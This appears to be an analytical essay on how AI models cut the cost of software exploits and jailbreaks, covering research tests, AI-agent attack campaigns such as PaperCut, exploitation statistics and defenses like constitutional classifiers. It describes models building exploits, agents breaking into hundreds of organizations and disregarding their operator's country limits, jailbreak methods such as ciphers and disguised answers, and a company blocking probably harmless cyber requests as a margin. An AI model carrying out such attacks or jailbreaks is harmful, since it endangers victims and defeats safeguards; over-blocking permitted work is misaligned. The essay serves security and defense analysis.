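The most complete attack was on Firefox. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of the research organization Epoch AI exploited the patch gap, the time between when a fix is published and when it reaches users' machines. Mozilla publishes fixes in Firefox's source code before it ships them. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox, some simple tools and whatever was public on the day of that version's release. The model had to build a web page that would steal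 a file from the computer of anyone who opened it. After one instruction to look for unshipped fixes, it worked without help (KIberblick, *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, 2026).

GLM-5.3 did this for all six versions current between September 17 and October 26, 2026, at about $1,000 each. It took 12 to 48 hours per version, according to a Russian news item, *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026).

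The table puts these results on one scale. The costs per success are calculated from the published averages, except for the Android and Windows figures, which the researchers reported, and the Firefox figure. These calculations spread the cost of failed attempts over the successful ones.

| Test | Model | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed software, standard defenses off (Wang and colleagues) | GPT-5.5 | 120 of 898 | about $260 |
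| 869 cases from the same benchmark (*DoGNAVY-Exploit*) | GLM-5.3 | 157 of 869 | about $116 |
| Running code in Chrome's V8 (Lee and Brumley) | Mythos Preview | 18 of 41 | about $1,400 |
| Taking over Windows from an ordinary account (Xiao and colleagues) | Mythos Preview | 8 of 21 | about $2,000 |
| Taking over Android from an installed app (Shehada and Qian) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 17 of 38 | $1,692 |
| Stealing a file through Firefox (Ament and colleagues) | GLM-5.3 | 6 of 6 versions | about $1,000 |

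Anyday Security's *“No Public PoC” Is Dead* (2026) reports a much lower figure, a median of $25.42 per exploit. The company says it gave GLM-5.3 only the public notice and the patch for hundreds of fixed flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Windows and Linux, and that the model caused at least a crash with more than 200 of them. Anyday offers these exploits to defenders who want to test their systems, so it benefits if people think exploits are cheap. It also doesn't report how many of the 200 became working exploits or what the failed attempts cost, which makes $25.42 hard to compare with the costs in the table. The one full takeover of a Linux machine it describes cost $48.65, which is believable for an easy flaw because the cheapest successes in the other tests also cost far less than the average.

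An n-day exploit can replace a burned zero-day only on unpatched machines, but there are often many of those. Across eight cases, Shehada and Qian found that fixes took a median of 181 days to get from the Linux kernel to Pixel phones. Only three of the 17 flaws they exploited appeared in Android's security bulletins. An attacker could therefore have used some of these public flaws for about half a year almost as if they were secret.

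AI also makes exploits cheaper to maintain. A routine software update can break an exploit by moving the things it relies on, even if nobody has noticed the attack or fixed the flaw. Shehada and Qian asked the model to adapt each of its 17 exploits to a newer version of the same kernel and to a neighboring one, and it succeeded all 34 times. The median cost was about $12 for the newer version and $33 for the neighboring one.

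### The cost of finding a new flaw

An attacker whose target installs every patch needs another zero-day. The security company Xint measured the cost of finding one, using a critical flaw in V8 that was not in the AI models' training data. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports that the best model available early in the year ran for 25 hours at a cost of $350 without finding the flaw. In July a model found it for $43, and in September another found it in 13 minutes for $4.24.

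Xint sells AI tools for finding flaws, and its test covered only one flaw, which it already knew existed. It also measured only the cost of finding the flaw, and an attack on Chrome would take much more work. The fall in price is still striking because Xint tested different models on the same flaw.

Anyone looking for an unknown flaw also pays for the searches that find nothing. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* illustrates this with a flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The successful run cost less than $50, but it was one of a thousand runs that together cost just under $20,000. Those runs also produced several dozen other findings, so each finding cost at most about $400–800. Some of the findings may be useless to an attacker, and the figure excludes the work of checking them.

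An attacker may not need to search separately for a new flaw. In the Firefox test, GLM-5.3 escaped the browser's sandbox through an unpublished flaw, so the $1,000 covered finding and exploiting a zero-day as well as exploiting the n-day that let the model in. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 obtained the secret 90 times through a flaw other than the one it was given. Some of these may have been known flaws in old software, but in a few cases the models abandoned the given flaw as useless and searched for another.

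Replacing a burned exploit takes skill as well as money, and the skill required may have fallen even more than the price. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to run code on a remote machine and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. The previous model, Opus 4.6, had a near-zero success rate at developing exploits by itself.

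### Can a secret flaw stay secret?

Axelrod and Iliev predicted that secret flaws would last less long when more people are looking for them. Suppose, as an invented example, that each group searching a program has a 2% chance of finding a particular flaw in a year. If five groups search independently, the flaw has a 90% chance of staying secret for the year, and if fifty do, the chance is 36%. Persistence, in Axelrod and Iliev's sense, can therefore fall sharply even if no searcher gets better.

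Real groups don't search independently, because many of them use the same few models. In the Firefox test, GLM-5.3 rediscovered the same unpublished sandbox flaw for every version. Anyone else who used the same model on Firefox that autumn might have found it too. After Epoch AI reported the flaw, Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159, and that one fix broke all six attacks.

ExploitGym gives a hint of how much different models overlap. Mythos Preview exploited at least 91 of the 120 flaws that GPT-5.5 exploited. But both models had been told where the flaw was, so this shows that the same flaws are easy for both to exploit, and is weaker evidence of whether they would discover the same ones unaided.

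An attacker who uses a public model to find a flaw has reason to think that others will soon find it too. A better private model gives the attacker an advantage for a while. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model matches the best closed models of half a year earlier. If that gap holds, anyone may be able to find by next summer a flaw that only the leading laboratories' models can find today. The flaws most likely to last are those that models are bad at finding, which are also hard for an attacker to replace.

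Researchers usually give a software maker up to 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, partly because they assume that nobody else has found it. The researcher Himanshu Anand argues that this assumption no longer holds, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Tom's Hardware's *Standard 90-day vulnerability disclosure policy is likely dead thanks to AI* describes two Linux kernel flaws that became public long before the 90 days were up, one of them after little more than a week. Early disclosure can have other causes, so these cases are weak evidence that several people had found the same flaw.

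Sellers of exploits have to deal with this too. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) proposes the name "half-day" for a zero-day in software that AI models are constantly searching, because the flaw is already "halfway to n" before anyone has exploited it. Buyers must assume that such a flaw will have a shorter life.

A half-day is a worse purchase than a traditional zero-day in several ways. Buyers usually can't inspect an exploit before they pay for it, so they risk buying one that they or a rival already have. If the seller found the flaw with another company's AI model, that company may know about it too. A flaw also loses value while the buyer and seller negotiate. D'Antoine still thinks that half-days are worth buying but that customers have to decide much earlier how and when to use them. This fits Axelrod and Iliev's prediction of earlier use.

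Her firm, Margin Research, works in this market and knows it well, but the article doesn't measure how long half-days last. Data on how often two sellers now offer the same flaw would be useful, but sellers have little reason to publish it.

An attacker who hears roughly what an unpublished flaw is about can skip most of the searching, which is the expensive part of finding a zero-day. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a maintainer of the programming language OCaml who gave such a rumor to his own AI agents. They found the exploit well before the public patch was available.

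This is one person's account, and he knows the software unusually well. If his experience is typical, it causes trouble for embargoes, the agreements under which a few developers prepare a fix in private. The programmer Simon Willison commented that open-source projects need a new process if an issue can become an exploit this fast. Such speed would also mean that an attacker could burn a zero-day by accidentally revealing which part of a program it affects.

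### Which exploits are still expensive?

According to the Russian news item, Epoch AI spent about $100,000 trying to build the same kind of attack on Chrome with GLM-5.3, a hundred times the cost of each Firefox attack. The method that worked on Firefox failed on Chrome, though a better model might succeed.

Flaws that depend on split-second timing also remain costly to exploit. In the Android study, most of the 21 failures came when the model reached its $1,250 limit, often while it was trying to make a fragile attack work from an ordinary app. Two of the 17 successful exploits worked only 30% and 10% of the time, and Shehada and Qian spent another $305 on the first without improving its success rate. Such an attack may be good enough for a criminal with thousands of potential victims, but it is much less useful to a spy with one target, because a failed attempt may crash the phone and reveal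 the operation.

None of the tests in the table covered what brokers pay most for, a chain that takes over a current phone remotely without any action by its owner. We can't tell from the 2024 prices whether AI has made such chains cheaper, because they predate these models. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* predicts that unproven reports of flaws will become cheap while dependable chains keep their value.

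A more recent price, for part of an exploit chain, is the $10,000 that Google pays to the first person who submits a working exploit for each of the V8 flaws that Lee and Brumley used, including flaws it has already patched. Mythos Preview's cost was about $1,400, so somebody with access to the model could have profited from the bounties. This suggests that Google set the reward for a time when the work took scarce human experts.

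Experienced researchers disagree about how long the hardest work will stay hard. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, an essay by a man who spent 15 years finding and exploiting flaws for a living, predicted that AI agents would soon produce full exploit chains. A friend of his at a large software company thought that layers of defenses would keep exploits hard to build even when flaws were easy to find. Another researcher noted that many of the best techniques have never been written down, so models may not have learned them. The Firefox result supports the essay's prediction, while the failure on Chrome fits the friend's view better.

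All these costs leave out some of what a real attacker pays. Xiao and colleagues point out that an attacker also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Shehada and Qian needed a server with 128 processors and a pipeline to run the model. Many of the tests also ran with the AI company's safeguards off. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress toward an exploit in any of its attempts.

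Safeguards add less to the cost of using an open-weight model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of simulated tests (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). These researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but the Firefox attacks also show what the model will do.

Price may matter most for software that few experts have bothered to attack. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* argues that routers, printers and hospital systems were safe partly because the best researchers spent their limited time on browsers and phones, which brought more money and prestige. An AI agent can try all of these targets. *Mako* (2026), a system for attacking websites, solved benchmark tasks for about $4.61 each. Real websites vary more than a benchmark does, but at that price an attacker can afford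 to try many of them.

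## Have attackers stopped saving their exploits?

If exploits are now easy to replace, attackers should use them sooner and on less important targets. By late 2026 some attackers were building exploits for newly public flaws within hours and using them on hundreds of organizations. There was much less evidence that anyone had stopped saving zero-days.

### What would count as evidence?

Outsiders can't see the exploits that an intelligence agency or a criminal group is holding back. They learn only about exploits that attackers use and defenders catch, so any test of the prediction is indirect.

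The best evidence that attackers have stopped saving exploits would be zero-days used on ordinary targets, such as schools and small companies. An attacker saving an exploit for an important occasion wouldn't use it there.

Researchers can also measure the time between a flaw's announcement and the first attacks on it, and count how many victims attackers reach with exploits that are only a few days old. Faster and larger attacks of this kind suggest that attackers can replace exploits quickly. They don't show that attackers have stopped saving exploits for secret flaws, because attackers have little reason to hold back an n-day exploit, which targets a flaw that is already public.

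Fast attacks on public flaws also happened before AI could help much. In March 2021, several groups were attacking unpatched Exchange servers three days after Microsoft released its patch.

### The PaperCut campaign

PaperCut makes software that schools and companies use to manage printing. On August 27, 2026, it published an advisory about two serious flaws. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that attackers had already combined the two and used them as zero-days. Within a day of the announcement, the security company Huntress and other researchers had built working exploits with language models.

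Four days after the advisory, another attacker started from scratch. GreyNoise, a security company that runs internet sensors to attract and study attacks, reconstructed the attack almost minute by minute. It thinks the attacker probably speaks Russian.

At 14:44 UTC on August 31, the attacker set up an empty workspace and downloaded the advisory, along with copies of the software from before and after the patch. Within 70 minutes, AI agents were comparing the two versions and testing exploits on servers in Africa. Meanwhile, the attacker compiled a list of targets that soon grew to about a thousand addresses. The attacker also built a small practice network with a vulnerable PaperCut server and eight invented users.

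At 18:39, just under four hours after starting, the attacker ran code on a real victim's server in Australia. By 21:00 the attacker had domain administrator rights there, which give full control of an organization's Windows network.

The full campaign began the next morning. Hundreds of AI agents broke into 11 organizations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. They ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. By the afternoon of September 2, the attacker had broken into at least 440 servers, which GreyNoise traced to 395 named organizations in 48 countries. Nearly half of the servers belonged to schools and other educational organizations, though GreyNoise thinks this mostly reflects who buys PaperCut.

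Most of these break-ins didn't go much further. The attacker collected login details from 280 of the servers and deeper system secrets from 147, but gained full control of only 12 organizations. Each takeover took between five minutes and almost two and a half hours and depended on weaknesses the victim already had. Some victims had left login details for powerful accounts on the PaperCut server, and some had not patched two Windows flaws from 2021. Others ran PaperCut on the machine that controlled the whole network, or from an account with full rights over it.

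Some of the other organizations might also have fallen if the attacker had tried. GreyNoise notes that the attacker left many compromised servers alone for days. But Cloudflare's web application firewall, a filter that inspects requests before they reach a server, stopped at least one attempted break-in.

The attacker was also careless about being recognized. GreyNoise had been tracking one of the campaign's two main IP addresses since early July, when it was already being used to attack equipment from Palo Alto, Citrix and other companies. The attacker could build a new exploit in an afternoon but had kept the same address for almost two months. Blocking that address in advance would have stopped at least part of the campaign.

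The agents didn't always follow instructions. The attacker had told them to avoid 28 countries, including Russia and China, but 20 of the 440 servers were in countries on that list. GreyNoise doesn't know why. If the attacker wanted to avoid trouble with the police in those countries, such mistakes could cause it.

The campaign is strong evidence that attackers can replace an exploit quickly, but weak evidence about whether they still save exploits, because this attacker used public flaws and had no secret to protect. The gap between announcement and attack was not unusually short, since the groups that attacked Exchange in 2021 had moved just as quickly. However, this attacker began work only after four days and then had the exploit ready in an afternoon. Statistics that measure only the time from announcement to attack would not show how little of that time the attacker needed.

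PaperCut also shows that exposing a zero-day may do little to protect other targets in the short term. The advisory revealed the original attackers' secret, and within a week someone else had used the same flaws to break into hundreds of organizations that had not yet installed the patch.

### A criminal zero-day for mass use

A case from May 2026 fits the prediction more closely. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that several prominent criminals planned a mass attack together, using a zero-day in a popular open-source tool that administrators use to manage computers through a web page. The exploit let someone who already had a valid password skip the second login step, such as a code sent to a phone.

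Google was highly confident that an AI model had helped the criminals find the flaw and write the exploit, though it didn't think they had used its own model, Gemini. The script had detailed help menus, tidy textbook formatting and many explanatory notes like those in teaching material. It also gave the flaw a severity score that the model had apparently made up.

These traces are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence of who found the flaw. As evidence that a model found it, Google points to the type of mistake, an exception to the login check that the tool's developer had written in and that contradicted the rest of the code. Traditional testing tools look for crashes and dangerous inputs, so they tend to miss errors like this. Language models are good at spotting them, though a careful person could have spotted this one too.

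The attack may never have worked. Google told the tool's developers about the flaw and thinks this may have stopped the criminals from exploiting it. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' own mistakes probably interfered with the attack.

Still, these criminals had a secret exploit and planned to use it on many victims at once. This could mean they weren't worried about replacing it, but Axelrod and Iliev's model predicts that criminals whose gains are steady would do the same however hard it was to replace. So the case suggests that AI can give zero-days to people who were never going to save them. It doesn't show whether spies have become less careful with theirs.

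In the same report, Google's evidence about state-backed groups mostly concerns preparation. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to an AI model to analyze known flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. Google says this gives the group a larger arsenal than it could practically manage without AI. But a larger arsenal is not evidence that the group has started using its exploits more freely.

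### Turning each patch into an exploit

In November, Google reported finding a system, which its analysts call exploit_agent, that automated much of what the PaperCut attacker did. According to Riley, they found it on a server that the system's operators had left exposed to the internet. The system used several language models to compare popular web software before and after each patch. When it found what looked like a security fix, it worked out the flaw, wrote an exploit and ran it without human approval.

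The same server held data taken from victims, many of them apparently French websites in media, entertainment and education. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google identified the operators' language from comments in the code but didn't name a group or a country. The server also held scripts for guessing passwords, so we can't tell from the stolen data alone how many of the system's own exploits worked.

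An operator with such a system has almost no reason to conserve n-day exploits. Every new patch can be used to develop another exploit, and the only cost is running the models. Google suggests that attackers may find working from patches more efficient than looking for zero-days, because a patch limits how much code they have to search. Its analysts think it highly likely that attackers will keep using these systems.

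The attackers also seem willing to accept a greater risk of detection. Google says that unsupervised AI systems currently leave a noisy trail, which makes them easier to detect. The replacement-cost model predicts this behavior for attackers who can easily replace their tools. A simpler explanation may be that the attackers want their agents to be quieter but haven't managed it yet.

Not everyone who uses such software is after easy victims. Google also saw attackers use CAIRN, an open-source system of several cooperating AI agents, during a break-in at an American aerospace organization. Another attacker adapted a similar system, PentAGI, and used it between late August and early October to scan organizations across Asia for flaws.

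### PHP2Shell

PaperCut was easy to exploit once the patch was public, but PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, seems to have been much harder. PHP is a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, and the flaws let an outsider run code on a server without logging in. PHP's developers released a patch on October 21, 2026.

Someone had tried to exploit the flaws before then. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to October 17, and *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) says that Amazon detected the early activity. *PHP2Shell in the wild* (OffSeq, 2026), from a company that runs decoy servers, describes a suspicious request made about 16 hours before the patch.

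Google defines a zero-day as a flaw that attackers exploit before a public patch exists, so a successful attack on October 17 would have counted as zero-day exploitation even if the attacker hadn't been keeping the flaws secret. The identifiers for the two flaws had been reserved on October 12, so the people preparing the fix already knew about them, and OffSeq says that news of the flaws leaked before the patch. The early attempts could have come from someone who learned of the flaws through the leak. An attacker who had known for longer would also have had good reason to act then, because a patch would soon make the exploit much less useful.

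Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of the patch, but Otto reports that most didn't work and that AI had probably written them. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counted 209,276 attack attempts from 414 addresses between October 21 and 28. Only two succeeded against its deliberately vulnerable servers. Both came from the same address, the first a week after the patch.

Some attackers did better against real targets. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports that attackers linked to China compromised 24 firewalls and hit targets in four countries. At around the same time, SC Media UK ran the headline *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

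These observations are compatible because decoys attract only some kinds of attack. OffSeq's decoys only imitate vulnerable servers, so they can record an attempt but not whether it would have worked. GreyNoise's decoys can confirm success, but they mainly catch people who attack everything they can find. A skilled group that picks its victims would have no reason to attack either. So for the first week, a working PHP2Shell exploit may have been a scarce tool that only a few groups had, even though the patch was public and anyone could ask an AI model to study it.

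### Counting exploited flaws

Individual campaigns can't show whether attacks in general have changed. Two organizations publish counts that might, and at first they seem to disagree.

VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, found little sign of a surge in the first half of 2026 (Garrity, 2026, *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). It counted 495 flaws for which evidence of attacks first appeared in those six months, 10% more than in the previous six. The number of newly published flaws grew by 45% over the same period, so the share that attackers used fell.

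Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January to August and concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation. The table compares the two, using Google's monthly averages as Mascellino (2026) reports them in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*.

| Measure | Before | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
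| Exploited flaws per month (Google) | 10.5 in 2025 | 18, January to August |
| Exploited zero-days per month (Google) | 8 in 2025 | 11, January to August |
| Flaws exploited within 31 days of publication (VulnCheck, half-year groups) | 196 in 2024, 194 in 2025 | about 200, January to June |
| Share of exploited flaws with attacks by the day of publication (VulnCheck) | 28.9% in 2025 | 23.4%, January to June |
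| Median time from publication to evidence of attack (VulnCheck) | 120 days in 2025 | 80 days, January to June |

They disagree partly because they count different things. VulnCheck gathers reports from many places, and 79 sources were each the first to report at least one of the 495 flaws it counted. A third of the flaws were in systems for managing website content, many in WordPress add-ons. VulnCheck's own decoys saw attacks on only 61 of the 495.

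Google's list is much shorter. In *Google*, an article for The Record, Greig (2026) reports a total of 141 exploited flaws in eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Google's analysts rely on their own investigations and on public reports they consider reliable, and they acknowledged in their review of 2025 that their zero-day count may miss some attacks. A rise in attacks on the business software that Google's customers use could therefore be clear in Google's figures but obscured by the WordPress add-ons in VulnCheck's. Google may also have detected a larger share of attacks in 2026.

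### Are attackers getting faster?

The fall in VulnCheck's median from 120 to 80 days may not mean that attackers are speeding up. When far more flaws are new, a larger share of the flaws that attackers pick will also be new, which could lower the median even if attackers took just as long over each flaw as before. Better monitoring would also shorten the median, because it depends on when somebody notices and reports an attack.

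The number of flaws attacked within a month of publication has held steady at about 200, which is harder to explain if AI has made n-day exploits much easier to build in general. Garrity cautions that evidence often surfaces long after an attack, so the figure for 2026 may still rise.

The change appears larger in Google's numbers, and most of it is in n-days. Subtracting the zero-days from the total leaves about 2.5 exploited n-days a month in 2025 and seven in 2026. N-days therefore account for 4.5 of the 7.5 additional exploited flaws each month. Google says the growth came from attackers quickly turning high-risk flaws into exploits "rather than a flood of new zero-days".

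One example is a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that an AI agent built by Hacktron AI discovered on its own. One group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were using it within seven. Some installed cryptocurrency-mining software on victims' machines, a common way for criminals to make a little money from almost any computer they can reach.

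Google is more careful about the cause, saying it is "possible" that attackers find it easier to have AI analyze patches than to search for new flaws. Attackers also have many more public flaws to choose from. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, and the number Google rates as high-risk rose from 131 to 350 (Woollacott, 2026, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*). With that many new flaws, attackers could exploit more of them without getting any faster.

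### Flaws that AI discovered

Garrity also checked whether attackers are more likely to use flaws that AI helped discover. Of 1,061 such flaws, attackers had used 14 (1.3%), about the same rate as for all flaws published in that period. He concludes that AI-assisted discovery has had a "real but modest" impact so far and that warnings about it have been overhyped.

The result is reassuring about flaws that researchers find and report, but it reveals little about those that attackers find, because criminals don't disclose the flaws they discover with AI. The zero-day in Google's May report became public only because Google found the criminals' script. Google thinks public data undercounts the flaws AI discovers, and calls the confirmed attacks on such flaws an early indicator rather than an established trend.

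For the same reason, one of Garrity's comparisons is less striking than it looks. Anthropic said its Claude model had identified 23,019 possible flaws in Project Glasswing, its program for finding flaws with AI, and Garrity found only one that attackers had used. But just 126 of the 23,019 had been published with their own identifiers. Attackers could hardly have learned about the rest from public notices, and if they had found one independently, nobody could have matched it to Anthropic's list. One in 126 is about 0.8%, which is not far below the usual rate.

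### Zero-days after June

VulnCheck's most useful figure on whether attackers still save their exploits is the share of flaws that attackers were already using by the day of publication. These are mostly zero-days or close to it. If attackers had begun to use their secret exploits more freely, this share should have risen. It fell from 28.9% to 23.4%, which was about 116 flaws in the first half of 2026.

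Those figures stop in June, though, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3, the model used in the Firefox attacks, in August. Google counted 22 exploited zero-days that month, twice the monthly average for the year so far. At that rate, a full year would bring 264, compared with 100 in 2023.

August also has a large effect on Google's average. The average is 11 zero-days a month over eight months, but it falls to 9.4 without August's 22. More than half of the increase over 2025 came from August. Google counts flaws rather than attacks, so a single exploit chain can add several to the total. The two PaperCut flaws, which attackers used together in late August, would add two.

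Even if the monthly count stays high, attackers may not have lowered their standards for using a zero-day. A group with twice as many exploits will use more of them even if it waits for equally important occasions. The count also treats a zero-day that an AI model found last week the same as one that a spy agency had kept for three years. To tell whether standards have changed, investigators would need to know how valuable the targets were and how long attackers had each exploit ready before using it. They can occasionally work out the timing. The PaperCut exploit was a few hours old when it reached its first victim, while researchers found a version of Stuxnet that was years older than the one that became famous.

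## Does fixing each jailbreak still hold back misuse?

When an AI company learns of a jailbreak, a way past its model's safeguards, it trains the model or its filters to block it. The attacker then needs another, much as they would need a new exploit after a software maker fixed the flaw they were using. Some jailbreaks are even easier to replace than the exploits in the PaperCut campaign. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that experts at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines AI models, needed about five hours to get models to help with biological misuse, but only ten minutes to get other harmful content.

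### What a fix costs the attacker

A jailbreak fix has two advantages over a software patch. The model runs on the company's own servers, so the fix reaches every user at once and leaves no unpatched machines to attack. The company can also inspect every use of the jailbreak, whereas a software maker usually hears of an exploit only after a victim notices something wrong. (Neither advantage applies to open-weight models.)

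In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, a jailbreak should therefore have less stealth than most exploits. Its persistence may be low too, because companies also look for jailbreaks that nobody has yet used to do harm. Anthropic pays people to report them and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets. Attackers who share a jailbreak can split the cost of finding it, but sharing also makes the company more likely to hear of it.

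Suppose an expert needs seven hours to find a jailbreak, at an invented wage of $200 an hour, and a criminal can make $300 a day with it. The jailbreak costs $1,400, so the criminal loses money if the company blocks it after four days and profits if it lasts five. If the next jailbreak takes only ten minutes to find, it pays for itself in under three hours. The company can make misuse unprofitable by fixing jailbreaks faster or making the next one harder to find, but it can't realistically fix them fast enough if each takes only minutes to find.

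How much each fix blocks also matters. An attacker may get around a block on a single prompt just by rewording it, but needs a different trick if the company blocks a whole family of related prompts.

The most valuable jailbreak to an attacker is a universal one. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines this as an approach that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of harmful requests in a field and produces detailed answers. The researchers argue that a novice would need one for a complex project such as making a chemical weapon, which raises many separate questions. With only narrow jailbreaks, the novice might have to find a new one every few steps.

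### Learning a family from one example

By 2024, attackers had publicly broken several promising defenses within hours of their release. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed that companies put less effort into blocking every attack in advance and more into learning quickly from the first few that succeed.

The researchers tested this on six known families of jailbreak. One hid requests in a cipher, and another gradually steered a conversation toward a forbidden topic. The researchers gave the defense one successful example from each family. A language model then wrote a thousand imitations of each example, aimed at different harmful requests. The researchers used these to train a filter that checks each prompt before the main model answers.

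Averaged over three models, new attacks from the same families succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before. Variants the filter had never seen succeeded less than 1/15 as often. Much of the improvement came from training on the imitations. Across both kinds of attack, about 12% succeeded when the researchers trained the filter without imitations, compared with about 1.3% when they used all of them. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

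This makes a blocked prompt harder to replace because most of its easy substitutes stop working too. Misspelling a few words or switching to another cipher no longer helps much, so the attacker has to invent a new approach, which takes more time and skill.

The result for unseen variants is closer to what a company would face, but it probably still overstates how well the defense works. The researchers chose the variants in advance, while a real attacker would keep adjusting a prompt until something worked. Needing fifteen times as many attempts may not matter much to an attacker who can make them for free.

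The study also assumed that the company can recognize a successful jailbreak afterwards. Peng and colleagues point out that even a fast response may not be enough if a single answer can do great harm. A fast response works better against misuse that takes many conversations, because the company then has time to step in.

### Filters that look for the subject

For the most dangerous subjects, Anthropic built filters that don't depend on earlier examples of the attacker's prompt. These filters, called constitutional classifiers, are based on a written list of what the model may and may not discuss. The list for chemical weapons lets the model explain high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model turns these rules into example conversations, and other programs translate, reword and disguise the conversations. The researchers then train one classifier to check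 what the user writes and another to check the model's answer as it appears. The second classifier can stop the answer partway through.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The task was to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got all ten answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

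However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical for everyday use. An improved version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The human attackers had spent their 3,000 hours on the prototype and had not yet tested the improved version.

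Later attacks broke classifiers of this generation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 high-risk jailbreaks, meaning that each got the model to answer at least six of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight questions, and those four took an average of 27 hours to find. The attackers scattered a request among harmless material or got the model to disguise its answer.

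Cunningham and colleagues responded by building a classifier that reads the answer together with the question, which makes disguises easier to spot. They then looked for ways to reduce the compute it needed. In the final version, a simple probe monitors the main model's internal activity as that model writes and passes about 5.5% of conversations to a larger classifier. The probe takes almost no compute to run, and it tends to make different mistakes from a classifier that reads only the text, so an attacker has to fool both.

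| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, separate checks on question and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

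The final system uses much less computation, but its improvement in security is less certain because it faced the fewest attempts. At the earlier system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

The person who found the one jailbreak in the final system spent 30 hours on it, while all participants together spent an estimated 1,736 hours, or about ten months of full-time work. An attacker can't know in advance who will succeed, so the total is probably the better guide to how much work it takes to replace a fixed jailbreak. A determined expert may be much faster than the average participant, though. Experts working outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for the version with a small and a larger classifier.

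A jailbreak can also be less useful than it seems, because the tricks that get past a filter often make the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two such attacks on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. A novice who cannot tell the right answers from the wrong ones would get little use out of the weakened model. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that a better one might preserve more of the model's ability.

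### Paying people to report jailbreaks

Anthropic raised its maximum reward to $35,000 for the later tests. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak can sell it to the company instead of using it or selling it to a criminal. If it takes 1,736 hours to find one high-risk jailbreak, the full reward comes to only about $20 an hour, so the money will mainly attract people who think they are much better than average at finding jailbreaks.

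A reward of that size won't tempt an attacker who expects to gain more from keeping the jailbreak secret. It can still hurt that attacker, because someone else may find and report the same jailbreak. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes how Anthropic applies this idea before release, by asking researchers to attack classifiers it has not yet deployed. Attackers never get to use the jailbreaks that the company fixes at that stage.

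### Why do some jailbreaks take minutes and others hours?

The best evidence from outside the companies comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, whose *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. According to Davies, the effort rose from ten minutes to seven hours. Every system the institute tested could still be bypassed in some way, according to the UK government statement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

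The improvement is also uneven. Davies says the latest models from some companies take about 30 minutes to jailbreak, while those from others take about five hours. More capable models aren't reliably harder to jailbreak, and differences in capability account for only about 10% of the variation in resistance in the institute's data. Davies attributes the gains to companies' dedicated work on a limited set of dangerous requests, which also explains why the same model can be hard to misuse for biology but easy to misuse for something else.

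Some subjects are harder to filter than others, even with the same investment. In cybersecurity, defenders routinely search for software flaws and write exploits, so their requests can look exactly like an attacker's. Anthropic published a list of what the cybersecurity filters on its Claude Fable 5 model should block. The list includes developing exploits and testing a client's network by attacking it, both of which security professionals do every day. The company also blocks many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a "safety margin".

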